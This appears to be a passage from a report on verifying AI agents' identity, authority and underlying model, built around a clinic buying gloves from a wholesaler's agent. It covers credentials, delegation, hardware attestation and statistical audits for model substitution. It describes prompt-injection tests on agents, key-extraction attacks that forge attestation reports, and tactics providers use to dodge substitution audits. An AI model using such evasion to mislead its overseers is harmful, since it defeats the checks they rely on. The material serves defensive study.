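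The clinic also checks the register's signature, the expiry date and the credential's current status. Suppose a thief copies Marlow's private key on Monday morning and Marlow reports it at noon. The register revokes the credential immediately, but if the clinic refreshes its status information once a day, it could keep accepting the thief's orders until nearly noon on Tuesday. If the register issued credentials that lasted an hour and refused to renew this one, the thief would have until about one o'clock on Monday, but the register would have to stay online to renew everyone's credentials. A protocol called CAEP lets an issuer notify relying parties as soon as it withdraws access, but only if they have subscribed. None of these methods cancels the orders the thief placed on Monday morning.

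The main kinds of credential work differently. X.509 is the usual format for web certificates. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone) gives identities to workloads (running programs), usually inside one organisation's systems. A decentralised identifier (DID) points to a document that lists its holder's public keys, and issuers can sign verifiable credentials about that identifier.

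| | X.509 web certificate | SPIFFE identity | DID with verifiable credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it identifies | A domain, sometimes also an organisation | A running program, such as spiffe://marlow.example/sales-agent | Whoever controls the identifier's keys |
| Check before issue | A certificate authority tests control of the domain and may check the organisation | Marlow's own system checks the program's user account, software package and host | None for many DIDs; each issuer checks the claims it signs |
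| Proof on presentation | A signature while setting up the encrypted connection | The same, on both sides, or a signed token | A signature that covers the clinic's challenge |
| Withdrawal | Revocation lists, status queries or short expiry | Mostly short expiry and automatic replacement | A status list for the credential; new keys for the DID |

Otsuka and colleagues explain that a rogue program on Marlow's server can't get the selling agent's SPIFFE credential simply by requesting it, because the issuing system examines the program making the request. But Marlow runs that system itself, so a SPIFFE identity gives the clinic no independent evidence that Marlow is a real company. Many web certificates don't provide that evidence either. Chan and colleagues suggest Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues web certificates automatically, as a model for people who run their own agents. Let's Encrypt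 can automate the work because a computer can test who controls a domain, but confirming that a wholesaler is licensed takes more than a test of domain control.

Marlow could reasonably use all three: SPIFFE inside its own systems, a certificate for its website and a verifiable credential from the register. These identify a program, a domain and a company respectively, so someone still has to sign statements linking them. Otherwise, the clinic could receive a genuine credential for Marlow Ltd while talking to somebody else's program.

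### Signed web requests

Many websites recognise automated visitors by a name that the visitor sends, and anyone can send the same name. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, is developing a protocol called Web Bot Auth that replaces the name with a signature. In the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), the sender signs its requests and publishes its public keys in a directory at a fixed place on its domain. A field called Signature-Agent gives the directory's location.

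Suppose the clinic rents its purchasing agent from a software firm called Tallis. When the agent asks Marlow's website for prices, Tallis's software signs the request and points to Tallis's domain. Marlow fetches the public key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, Marlow knows that someone with Tallis's private key sent the request, and it can complain to Tallis if the agent misbehaves.

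Marlow still doesn't know which of Tallis's customers the agent is working for, or whether that customer approved a £900 order. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* describes the same limit in Web Bot Auth, which verifies the agent's provider but doesn't establish whether the user authorised a particular action. A delegation token could supply the missing authorisation. Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, and the identity company Tools for Humanity have proposed a separate framework to help websites establish who is behind an agent. In the meantime, the fraud-prevention company Seon checks Web Bot Auth signatures and lets its customers combine the result with device and behaviour data. Those customers can then ask for more proof of identity when a request looks risky.

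### Standards at the end of 2026

The general-purpose parts are mature. X.509, OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect, DIDs and verifiable credentials are published standards. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) reports that SPIFFE has reached "graduated" status at the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body for cloud software. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block runs SPIFFE and OAuth together in production.

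Most of the work specific to agents is still in draft. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (Meunier and Major, 2026) carries a notice that the IETF has not endorsed it and that it has no formal standing. It is an early version of Web Bot Auth, which Meunier (2025) announced to web engineers in May of that year. Web Bot Auth became a working-group draft on 1 September 2026, according to the document history of the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), but the group hasn't finished a standard. Another IETF group, WIMSE, has a draft on signed requests between workloads, and Sheffer circulated its third revision in April 2026.

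AIMS, a more ambitious proposal for agent authentication, combines SPIFFE, OAuth and other standards, and ties each agent to a human or organisational owner. It is only an individual draft, and when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April 2026, its security considerations section still read "TODO Security".

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, has a finished protocol called CIBA that lets an agent ask an absent user for approval on another device, such as a phone. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that people could keep up with the number of requests autonomous agents would make. The foundation's proposed on-behalf-of tokens, which name the user and the agent separately, would leave a clearer record than an agent using its owner's login.

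In the United States, NIST has published design advice but no agent identity standard. Its ten tenets of 27 October 2026 call for agents to have their own identities, traceable to whoever launched them, and only minimal, temporary access. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST acknowledges current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. NIST plans demonstrations and a practice guide.

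Companies are already introducing such credentials. Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced in *Amazon IAM enables identity federation to external services using JSON Web Tokens* (2025) that customers' workloads could present short-lived signed tokens to outside services. Biometric Update reported that by December 2026 AWS was previewing a feature that gives separate identities to agents sharing one set of access rights. Each identity is based on information from the AWS service that runs the agent, and outside services can check the resulting SPIFFE credentials. If Marlow used this feature, the clinic could learn which program in Marlow's account had sent a message.

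### Which changes make a different agent

In a February 2026 concept paper, NIST asked whether an agent's identity should persist or depend on its current task, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Existing proposals conflict on this question.

If Marlow replaces its agent's model, the part of the agent's identifier that refers to the system should change under Chan and colleagues' scheme. If Marlow only fine-tunes the model, the new system identifier should also link to the old one. Otsuka and colleagues describe a stricter framework that puts a hash of the model's parameters and the software version in the agent's DID document, so any change to the model invalidates the agent's identity.

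Drake (2026) takes the opposite approach in *Agent Identity Registry System*, an individual IETF draft. Each agent gets a permanent identifier that stays the same when its name, credentials, hardware or operator changes. No administrator can revoke or reassign the identifier, though relying parties can still refuse the agent. The registry records that the agent is the same one as before, and other services judge its behaviour.

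A permanent identifier would help the clinic pursue an old complaint, but it could mislead the clinic when forecasting deliveries. If Marlow sold its agent to a firm with no warehouse, the agent would keep its identifier and its good delivery record. A hash of the model wouldn't reveal the sale either. The clinic would do best with a permanent identifier and a dated list of changes to the operator, model and instructions.

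Changes to the instructions are the hardest to handle. Chan and colleagues treat the system prompt as an attribute of an instance, so a new prompt doesn't by itself change the system identifier. SPIFFE can detect the change if the prompt is part of the software package whose hash the issuing system checks, but not if the agent loads the prompt from a database, because the hash then stays the same. A credential could include a hash of the prompt itself, but that hash would change completely whether Marlow corrected a spelling mistake or told the agent to claim that everything is in stock. Someone would have to read the new prompt to know which had happened.

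If Marlow copies its agent along with its private key, both copies pass the same checks. Otsuka and colleagues warn that an operator could run hundreds of copies to inflate its influence in a reputation system. Drake's draft is meant to make this expensive at its two highest levels of assurance by requiring a separate physical security chip or token for each identity. Marlow could still buy ten chips and register ten identical agents as separate identities, even though ten good opinions from them would be worth little more than one.

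Sessions also split and merge. Chan and colleagues would let a session keep its ID when the user saves and reopens it. If a user asks for a second answer and continues from both, each branch gets a new ID with a link to their common ancestor, so an incident before the split remains visible in both. An instance that combines two others gets its own ID with links to both. These links depend on the operator noticing how sessions are related, and a user can break one by pasting an old conversation into a new session.

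### Chains of sub-agents

Suppose the clinic's purchasing agent delegates the price search to a sub-agent, which uses another company's agent to arrange delivery. When the delivery agent contacts Marlow, Marlow needs a way to trace that agent's authority back to the clinic.

On-behalf-of tokens handle a single hand-over. The purchasing agent exchanges the clinic's token and its own credential for a new token that names both parties in separate fields. For longer chains, Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service in the chain trace authority back to the original principal. They also cite a survey in which only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility of how their agents communicate with one another.

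The basic rule for such chains is that permissions may stay the same or shrink at each step but never grow. If P₁ is the set of actions that the clinic allows its purchasing agent, and P₂ and P₃ are the permissions that the next two agents receive, then:

P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ P₃

The symbol ⊇ means the set on the left contains everything in the set on the right. For example, the clinic lets its purchasing agent spend up to £900 on gloves and their delivery. The purchasing agent lets the search agent collect quotes but spend nothing. If the search agent then authorises the delivery agent to spend £50, Marlow should reject the payment, even though £50 is within the clinic's limit. Marlow has to see every step to do this, because comparing only P₁ with P₃ would not reveal the problem.

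Permissions are easy to compare when they are limits in pounds. They are much harder to compare when one company's is called "orders.write" and another's is "procurement-basic", since no shared vocabulary establishes which is narrower. South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent restate the permissions in its own system's terms. In their example, a project management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent restates the request as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and the user or the first agent approves that reading. This leaves a useful record, but it relies on the accounting agent's system to enforce the agreed limits.

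Chan and colleagues propose using links between IDs to trace a chain of agents. In their example, a scammer's agent starts several others, possibly with different operators, to make fraudulent phone calls. The police could follow the links from a call back to the first agent and its user. They might also be able to trace the user through internet addresses, so the paper claims only that IDs would save time. The scammer could choose operators that don't issue IDs, so the paper suggests that telephone companies might demand an ID before connecting an agent.

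For now, the clinic can avoid most of the problem by keeping the chain short. Its sub-agents can collect quotes and compare delivery dates without any authority to buy. Only the purchasing agent, using a delegation token signed by the practice manager, should place the order with Marlow.

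## Proving which model ran with trusted hardware

The clinic can learn who runs the selling agent from an operator credential, and Marlow can learn who approved the order from a delegation token, but neither document contains evidence about the model. Marlow's server could supply that evidence by sending a signed report of its configuration with every message. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, released software that works this way. The receiving organisation compares the reported model, tools and system prompt with a list that the sender's organisation approved earlier. Simulated versions of these checks stopped the replacement of an agent's model in all 75 trials. Without the checks, every replacement succeeded, because the substitute model did its job and nothing in its behaviour revealed the swap.

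But the calling agent's own server produces the report, and Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that their system can't detect a false report from a compromised server. A dishonest Marlow could likewise run one model and report another. The simulation didn't test this, since it compared the running model with the approved one inside a single program.

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares a software report to an aircraft crew's own logbook. A sealed flight recorder is better evidence because the crew didn't build it and doesn't control who opens it. Remote attestation is meant to give computers such a recorder by having the processor sign a report of the software it loaded, using a key that the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to reach.

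### From loading to signing

The report comes from a trusted execution environment, and the main designs differ in how much they enclose. Intel's SGX protects selected parts of a program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. A virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential virtual machine. Its memory is encrypted, so the cloud company that runs the physical machine can't read it. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of this hardware, the larger enclosure suits a complete agent better but requires everyone to trust more software.

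Suppose Marlow starts its agent in a confidential virtual machine. The software loads in layers, and each layer hashes the next one before starting it. These hashes, called measurements, go into a register that software can add to but can't overwrite.

A toy register shows why this works. For each new component, the register multiplies its old value by 10, adds the component's hash, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. It starts at 0, and the hashes are 21 for the firmware, 35 for the system software and 64 for the model's weights.

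Firmware: (10 × 0 + 21) mod 97 = 21  
System software: (10 × 21 + 35) mod 97 = 51  
Weights: (10 × 51 + 64) mod 97 = 89

If Marlow loads different weights, with a hash of 65, the register ends at 90. If it loads the right weights but before the system software, the register ends at 59. The final number therefore depends on every component and on the order of loading. (With this rule Marlow could easily find other components that also give 89. Real registers combine the values with a proper hash function, which makes that impractical.)

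Next, someone on the clinic's side sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that works like the challenge in an operator credential check. The processor puts the nonce and the measurements into a report and signs the report with its attestation key.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks on the report. The signature must lead through a chain of certificates to the processor's manufacturer. The measurement must match a reference value the checker already trusts, such as 89. The nonce must be the one the checker sent. If all three checks pass, the checker has evidence that a genuine trusted execution environment started with the approved software.

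That evidence describes the machine at startup. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* points out that a nonce shows when the machine signed its measurements but not when it took them. Marlow's machine may have started three weeks ago. If its software can load a second model later without recording the change, a report signed this morning will still contain the first model's hash. The software's hash only identifies which software is running, so somebody has to read that software and confirm that it measures every model before using it.

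### Who does the checking

In the RATS architecture, which the IETF published in January 2023, the verifier examines the technical evidence and the relying party makes the decision.

| Role in RATS | Task | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | Marlow's server |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can produce reliable evidence | The chip's manufacturer |
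| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The model's developer and the software's suppliers |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and signs a result | A checking service that the clinic trusts |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The clinic |

A dental clinic isn't going to keep a list of good firmware hashes for every server processor. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* says the verifier exists because the evidence can be too complex to realistically expect every relying party to assess it.

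Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to arrange the exchange. In the passport model, Marlow sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to customers. In the background-check model, Marlow sends the evidence to the clinic, which forwards it to the verifier. With forty clinics asking for prices, the passport model avoids a lot of repeated checking, but the result could be out of date by the time the fortieth clinic sees it. A background check gives a fresher result, but the verifier must be available during every deal and can learn who is buying from whom.

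The evidence can also be sensitive. If it includes Marlow's firmware version and that version has a known weakness, an attacker who sees the evidence learns which weakness to exploit. Marlow may reasonably prefer to show its evidence to one verifier instead of forty strangers.

In RATS, a relying party doesn't believe that an attester meets its requirements until it receives a satisfactory result, even if the verifier is offline. A buyer following this rule would avoid FIRE's earlier error, in which Marlow's trust score rose after its attestation failed.

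Hardware attestation still requires trusting someone. If an attacker steals attestation keys in the factory, or persuades the manufacturer to certify a key the attacker holds, the resulting reports pass the signature check. Sokolov says that attestation changes whom the clinic has to trust, since it now relies on the chip maker's endorsements and the verifier's independence. The clinic has probably never compared chip makers on this point, and has only a few to choose from.

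### From a hash to a named model

The clinic can't identify the model from a measurement of 89 alone. It also needs a statement from developer D that 89 is the measurement of model M.

The developer can link the weights to a named model by hashing the weight files, listing the hashes beside the model's name and version, and signing the list. The verifier checks the signature and compares the list with the measurement in the hardware report. Every operator who runs that release can use the same signature.

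The signature covers exactly the files that the developer hashed. Many operators run a compressed copy of a model, which stores each number in fewer bits to save memory and therefore has a different hash. If the developer hasn't signed that copy, somebody else has to vouch that it came from M, and the clinic has to trust them too. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves without changing the original files. The model's hash still matches when an adapter is used, so the hardware report needs to include a separate measurement of the adapter.

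Measuring the weights takes extra engineering, and Sokolov notes that not all deployments do it. An attestation of an ordinary confidential virtual machine may cover the boot process but not the model. The standard format for publishing reference values, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest, was still an IETF draft in 2026, so a verifier can't assume that every developer's hashes will be in the same format.

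Proving which model ran is harder when the weights are secret. A developer can publish the hash of a closed model without revealing the model, because nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights. If the model is open, anyone can also download the files, confirm that their hash is 89, and test the model. If it is closed, a matching hash shows that the same files ran as last time, but outsiders have to trust the developer's claim that those files are M.

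Bicakci considers a public agency that uses a language model to help assess grant applications. The agency wants to keep the model and its scoring rubric secret so that applicants can't tailor their applications to the model. Applicants want to know that the agency used the model and rubric it declared. Bicakci proposes a signed record for each application, containing hashes of the original document and of the cleaned-up text the model received, a measurement of the model and rubric, and the output. An independent auditor can check the record against the approved versions. The applicants still have to trust the auditor, and Bicakci notes that "remote attestation does not certify that the model made a good decision."

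### The graphics processor and the reply

Large language models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), but a confidential virtual machine normally protects only the main processor's memory. This leaves the weights and the text passing through the GPU exposed to whoever controls the host. Nvidia's H100 has a confidential mode that extends the protection to the GPU, which can then sign its own report.

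The GPU's report covers its identity, its firmware and whether it supports confidential computing, but not which model is running. Software in the confidential virtual machine measures the weights before sending them to the GPU over an encrypted link. The verifier needs reports from both the GPU and the main processor, and must confirm that they come from the same machine. Otherwise, Marlow could combine its own processor's report with one from a GPU in another building. The main processor can prevent this by including a hash of the GPU's report in its own signed report. RATS calls such a machine a composite device, with a lead attester that collects evidence from the other parts.

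Even if both reports are genuine, Marlow could keep one attested server for inspections and answer its customers from a cheaper one. The clinic therefore needs a link between the reports and the reply it received.

One solution is to tie the report to the connection. The attested software generates a key pair, keeps the private key inside the trusted execution environment and has the processor include a hash of the public key in the report. The clinic uses that public key to set up an encrypted connection. Only software holding the private key can read what the clinic sends, so the cheaper server can't take over the connection.

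The other solution is to tie the report to the reply. The software hashes the reply together with the clinic's nonce, and the processor includes the hash in a signed report. This requires a new report for every reply, but the clinic can keep the report and show it to somebody else in a dispute.

Sokolov tried the second approach on a software imitation of a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that stores measurements and signs them. The test had four cases:

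- With the expected measurements and a fresh nonce, the result was "attested".
- With a different measurement for the model, the signature was valid but the result was "contested".
- With an old report sent in answer to a new nonce, the result was "expired".
- With a forged outcome attached to a genuine report, the check failed and the verifier rejected it.

The separate labels help a buyer distinguish a stale report, which may be an accident, from a valid signature over the wrong model, which is evidence of a discrepancy that Marlow should have to explain. Sokolov's test was small, though. It used an imitation chip, which can't provide a hardware guarantee, and a stand-in number for the model instead of a hash of real weights.

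The link holds even if the clinic can't get the same text by rerunning the enquiry, because the report only ties this reply to this state of the machine.

### Omega, a complete design

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that combines these pieces. Omega runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine, on an AMD processor with an H100 GPU. A small monitor has the highest privileges. Below it are the software that manages the agents and the software that controls the hardware. The agents and the model service have the lowest privileges and can't read or change anything above them. Agents have no network access of their own, so every call to a tool or another agent goes through the managing software, which checks it against a written policy.

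At start-up, the processor measures the monitor, and a virtual Trusted Platform Module measures each component that loads afterwards. Omega then attests the GPU and opens an encrypted link to it. To connect, a user sends a nonce and receives a processor report containing that nonce, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of a public key for the connection.

The user then submits a task, a policy and another nonce. Omega fetches and measures the agent's code, the model, any adapters and the agent provider's policy. When the agent finishes, Omega measures the user's input, the user's policy and the result, and returns a report that combines these measurements with the stored ones. This is called differential attestation because only the new parts need measuring after the first request.

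| What Omega attests | Added time | When |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | 8.3 seconds | On first connecting |
| Model | 15.6 seconds | On first use |
| Agent | 1.6 seconds | On first use |
| Input and result | About 0.2 seconds | Every request |

Attestation therefore takes nearly 26 seconds for a first request and about a fifth of a second for later ones. Each turn of an agent's work also took 7% longer on average under Omega than in ordinary virtual machines, and 36% longer than in containers, lighter packages that share one operating system. Omega was still 5% to 20% faster than giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine. These comparisons exclude measurement time. None of the delays would matter much to a wholesaler answering price enquiries.

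The policies are meant to limit what a misled agent can do, for example by allowing a purchase only once or requiring the user to confirm a bank transfer. Bodea and colleagues attacked agents with injected instructions. About 98% of the attacks succeeded without the policies and none succeeded with them, although in the bank transfer test the protection depended on the user refusing to confirm. They wrote a policy for each kind of attack they then tested, so the result doesn't show how well the policies would stop other attacks. The agents also still made more mistakes when attacked, even with the policies. One model made the correct tool call for 99% of requests in normal use, 71% when its input contained malicious instructions, and 81% when the policies were added.

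Omega's security argument also has gaps. Bodea and colleagues tested a prototype without the isolation between privilege levels or the measured start-up. They estimated from a separate test that the isolation would add at most 0.03% to running time, which seems believable, but nobody has shown the whole design working at once. They also checked the attestation protocol with an automated prover, but the proof assumes that the processor's and GPU's own attestation works correctly. The design does not address physical attacks.

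### An operator hosting open weights

Suppose Marlow downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a cloud company's confidential virtual machine with an H100. The clinic's agent sends an enquiry and a nonce. Marlow's agent replies with a quote, the two hardware reports and the developer's signed list of hashes. The verifier checks these and finds that a genuine processor started the listed software, and that the software loaded weights that D signed as M and recorded this reply to this enquiry.

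This is the strongest claim about a model that the hardware can support, and it rules out a cheaper substitute as long as the hardware is sound. But the weights are only one part of the agent the clinic is negotiating with.

The report can include a hash of the agent's code, but Marlow wrote that code and only Marlow has it, so there is no public reference value to check the hash against. The code might send the enquiry to model M, throw away the answer and send the clinic a fixed price instead. To rule this out, Marlow could publish the code or show it to an auditor. Marlow could also use a separate model service that signs its output, so that the clinic can compare the model's answer with the message it received.

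The system prompt raises a similar difficulty, since its hash doesn't reveal its contents. Marlow could send the clinic the text, and the clinic could hash it and compare the result with the hash in the report. But a seller won't want to share a prompt that contains its lowest acceptable price. Even publishing the hash of a short prompt is risky, because a buyer can hash likely prompts until one matches. The seller can prevent this by adding a long string of random characters to the prompt before hashing it.

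Memory changes with every conversation, so no developer or auditor could publish a reference value for it. Omega encrypts an agent's saved memory and numbers the entries, which stops the cloud company from altering them or restoring an old version. This protects entries only after the agent has written them, so if a malicious email tricks the agent into recording that the clinic has already paid, Omega will store and protect that false entry too.

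Forough and colleagues also point out that protecting one component doesn't automatically protect the rest of an agent's work. In the typical agent they describe, outside databases and tools are beyond the protected boundary or only partly covered. Marlow's stock database would usually be one of them, so an attested agent can still pass on a false stock figure.

Omega's reports are also designed for the person who gave the agent its task, while the clinic is a stranger on the other side of a deal. The clinic could take the user's place by submitting its price enquiry as a task. That would work for a single question, but a negotiation that Marlow started would need a report designed for the other party, because the agent's memory would already contain Marlow's instructions and earlier messages.

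### An agent calling a closed model

Many operators send text to a developer's model through an API (a fixed way for one program to make requests of another) and receive an answer, rather than hosting a model themselves. Marlow can still run its agent's code inside a trusted execution environment, but the weights are on the developer's machines.

The hardware report covers the code that makes the call. If the verifier knows that code, the verifier can confirm that the agent connects only to the developer's web address, checks the site's certificate and asks for model M by name. The verifier still can't tell which weights produced the answer, because Marlow's report would be the same if the developer had updated the model overnight, switched to a compressed copy or sent easy questions to a smaller model.

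The clinic has still gained something, because the measured code prevents Marlow from quietly calling a cheaper service. The clinic still has to trust the developer to supply the model it advertises, but it may be happier relying on a large developer with many customers than on a wholesaler it met this morning. The gain is much smaller if the address belongs to a reseller, which can also substitute a different model.

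Developers can close the gap by attesting their own services. Bicakci describes Microsoft Azure's Confidential AI Inferencing, which runs a language model inside an Intel TDX virtual machine and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, its software and its system prompt. Anthropic has also published a technical approach to confidential inference. With such a service, Marlow's agent could check the model's report before sending the enquiry, then include the report in the evidence for the clinic.

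The two reports would have to refer to each other, for the same reason the processor's report has to refer to the GPU's. Forough and colleagues list attestation across chains of several agents as an open problem, and found no established framework that joins the existing parts from end to end. Each extra service can use different hardware, a different verifier and a different rule for how recent a report must be.

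A developer could instead let Marlow host the closed model. Birkholz and colleagues describe a use of RATS in which a manufacturer supplies an encrypted model and releases the key only to a device that passes attestation. Marlow would run the model without being able to read it, and the clinic would get a hardware report on the weights, as in the open-weight case. The developer would be relying on the hardware to protect its most valuable property. Without such an arrangement, outsiders can only test the service's answers statistically for signs of a substitute model.

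### When the operator owns the machine

The makers of these processors designed them for a customer who rents a computer and doesn't trust the company that owns it. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, a notice about research on the processors' weaknesses, describes the intended protection as privacy and integrity even against an attacker who controls all the system's software. The clinic, however, distrusts Marlow, which is the customer. This makes no difference while the hardware works, since Marlow can't change what the processor signs, but it matters a great deal if Marlow has the server in its own stockroom and can open the case.

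In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on this hardware: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. TEE.fail, by a team at Purdue University and Georgia Tech, affects Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, according to SecurityWeek. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment for the attack cost under $1,000 and that the researchers had in some cases obtained secret attestation keys from fully updated machines in trusted status. The researchers also showed that an attacker could use such keys to defeat Nvidia's GPU attestation and run AI workloads without any hardware protection.

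If Marlow obtained an attestation key, nearly all the protections described above would fail. Marlow could load the weights that give 90 and sign a report containing 89. The nonce would be fresh, the certificates would lead to the manufacturer and the developer's signed list would be genuine. Hashing the reply wouldn't help either, because Marlow could sign a report for any reply. The equipment needed to extract a key costs roughly as much as one large order of gloves, and Marlow might be able to deceive all forty clinics with a single stolen key. The attack still takes skill and access to the machine, so attestation does make cheating harder, though not as hard as the word "hardware" suggests.

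AMD and Intel don't regard this as a failure of their products because they consider physical attacks of this sort out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail in SEV-SNP for this reason, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to a report from the group behind Battering RAM. AMD has made at least one exception, releasing firmware fixes in December 2025 for another flaw that requires physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the fixes as an extra layer of defence against an attack still outside the company's threat model.

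That position is reasonable for a bank renting servers in a guarded data centre. But it leaves the clinic unprotected against a seller who owns the machine. A verifier can't fix this by requiring the latest updates, because the researchers extracted keys from fully updated machines.

Birkholz and colleagues had already noted in 2023 that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may trust a device on its own premises but not one that somebody else owns. They suggested that an owner could endorse its own devices. A cloud company could do this by signing a list of the processors in its data centres. The clinic's verifier would then accept reports only from listed processors, and Marlow would need an accomplice inside the data centre to get at the hardware.

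This means the cloud company has to be trusted again, which confidential computing was supposed to avoid. That is reasonable for the clinic, since a cloud company has little to gain from helping a glove wholesaler pass off a cheaper model. It is less reasonable when the cloud company operates the agent itself, because the same organisation then owns the machine and makes the claim about which model ran.

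A host doesn't always need physical access to the hardware to attack it. In 2026 Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, a flaw in AMD processors that let a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge attestation reports. The attack worked through firmware that AMD's threat model treats as untrusted, so it broke a protection AMD had promised. A good verifier keeps track of such discoveries and refuses processors that lack the fixes. It would also need to withdraw a result that it signed before the discovery and that Marlow has been showing to customers since.

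## Checking the claimed model without trusted hardware

Marlow itself may not know which model its agent runs. Suppose it rents the model through a reseller that charges less than the developer. The reseller could pass each request to the advertised model or answer it with a cheaper one, and Marlow would see only the text of the reply in either case. It might then sign a false provenance attestation in good faith.

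Researchers call it model substitution when a provider (the company running the model) serves a different model from the one it advertised. Without attested hardware, anyone who wants to detect this has to work from the model's answers or from extra evidence the provider agrees to supply.

### The shadow API audit

In late 2025, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues audited "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from (*Real Money, Fake Models*, 2026). They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of them, so a buyer who insisted on an operator credential would probably have ruled out most of the market.

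Zhang and colleagues then tested 24 endpoints, covering eight models on each of three services. They used a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of questions, turns the answers into a list of numbers and finds the known model with the closest list. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed this check. On two of the services, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

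In a separate trial with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints and missed 5% of substitutions. Eleven failures are far more than a 3% false-positive rate would produce by chance, but any single match could still be wrong. Two of the eleven matched a larger, more expensive model from the same family as the advertised one, a substitution that would not save the operator money. Zhang and colleagues say a fingerprint match is evidence that a particular model is behind an endpoint, but not proof.

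The worst drop in quality was for Gemini-2.5-flash, even though all three services' endpoints passed the fingerprint check. The model correctly answered 83.82% of the questions in MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, through the official API, but about 37% through each of the services. The researchers conjecture that the services ran the right model but cut its thinking budget, the amount of text it may write while working through a problem. If so, an attestation of the weights would have been true even though the buyer received far worse answers. An attestation therefore needs to include settings such as the thinking budget.

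### Testing whether two models are the same

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so an auditor has to compare probabilities instead of single answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, set this up as a hypothesis test. Let P_spec(y | x) be the probability that the specified model gives answer y to prompt x, and P_actual(y | x) the same probability for whatever the provider is running. The null hypothesis is that the provider is honest:

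H₀: P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x) for every prompt x in the auditor's range

The alternative hypothesis is that the two differ for at least one prompt. A test's power is its probability of rejecting H₀ when there is a substitution.

Model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed in 2024, measures the difference with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

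E means the average, a and a′ are answers from a trusted copy of the model, and b and b′ are answers from the API. The function k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or part of a word). If both sources run the same model, answers from different sources agree as often as answers from the same source, so the terms cancel.

Suppose the auditor asks for the colour of a glove in one word. The advertised model answers "blue" 80% of the time and "white" 20%, while the substitute gives each answer half the time. The probability that two answers match is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 if both come from the advertised model, and 0.5 if at least one comes from the substitute.

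MMD² = 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18

Even for an honest provider, MMD² would rarely be exactly zero in a finite sample, so the auditor uses a permutation test to estimate how large a value chance can produce. The auditor mixes all the answers together, splits them at random into two groups, and recalculates MMD², repeating this many times. If 12 of 1,000 splits give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is 0.012, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the auditor rejects H₀.

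The provider can weaken this test by substituting only some of the answers. If a fifth of the requests go to the substitute, the API answers "blue" 74% of the time and MMD² drops to 0.0072. That is a twenty-fifth of its value under full substitution, because MMD² depends on the square of the substituted share. In practice, Cai and colleagues found that the test did no better than chance when a compressed copy of a large Llama model supplied a fifth of the answers.

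They tried several other methods too, mostly against compressed copies, which engineers call quantised models.

| Method | Result | How a provider can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Training a classifier to recognise a model's style | About 50% accuracy between original and quantised models, the same as guessing | Quantise the model |
| Asking the model what it is | Family or developer name at best; under 5% success on details such as size | Add a line to the system prompt |
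| Running benchmarks | 78.17% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama on a general knowledge test, 77.84% for its quantised copy | Recognise the questions |
| Turning randomness off and comparing the text | No exact match between the APIs and a local copy over 100 queries | No need, since honest services fail too |
| Comparing log probabilities | A much stronger signal, though hardware and software also shift the values | Withhold them |

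The classifier does better when the substitute is an unrelated model. Earlier work with the same method reported about 98% accuracy in telling different models apart, and about 80% in telling larger from smaller models in the same series.

Log probabilities show how likely each token was under the model, so they contain much more information than the text alone. But the provider has to expose these values, and the auditor needs a copy of the weights to compute others for comparison. Cai and colleagues report that in March 2025, OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, while Anthropic's returned none.

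### Recognising the inspector

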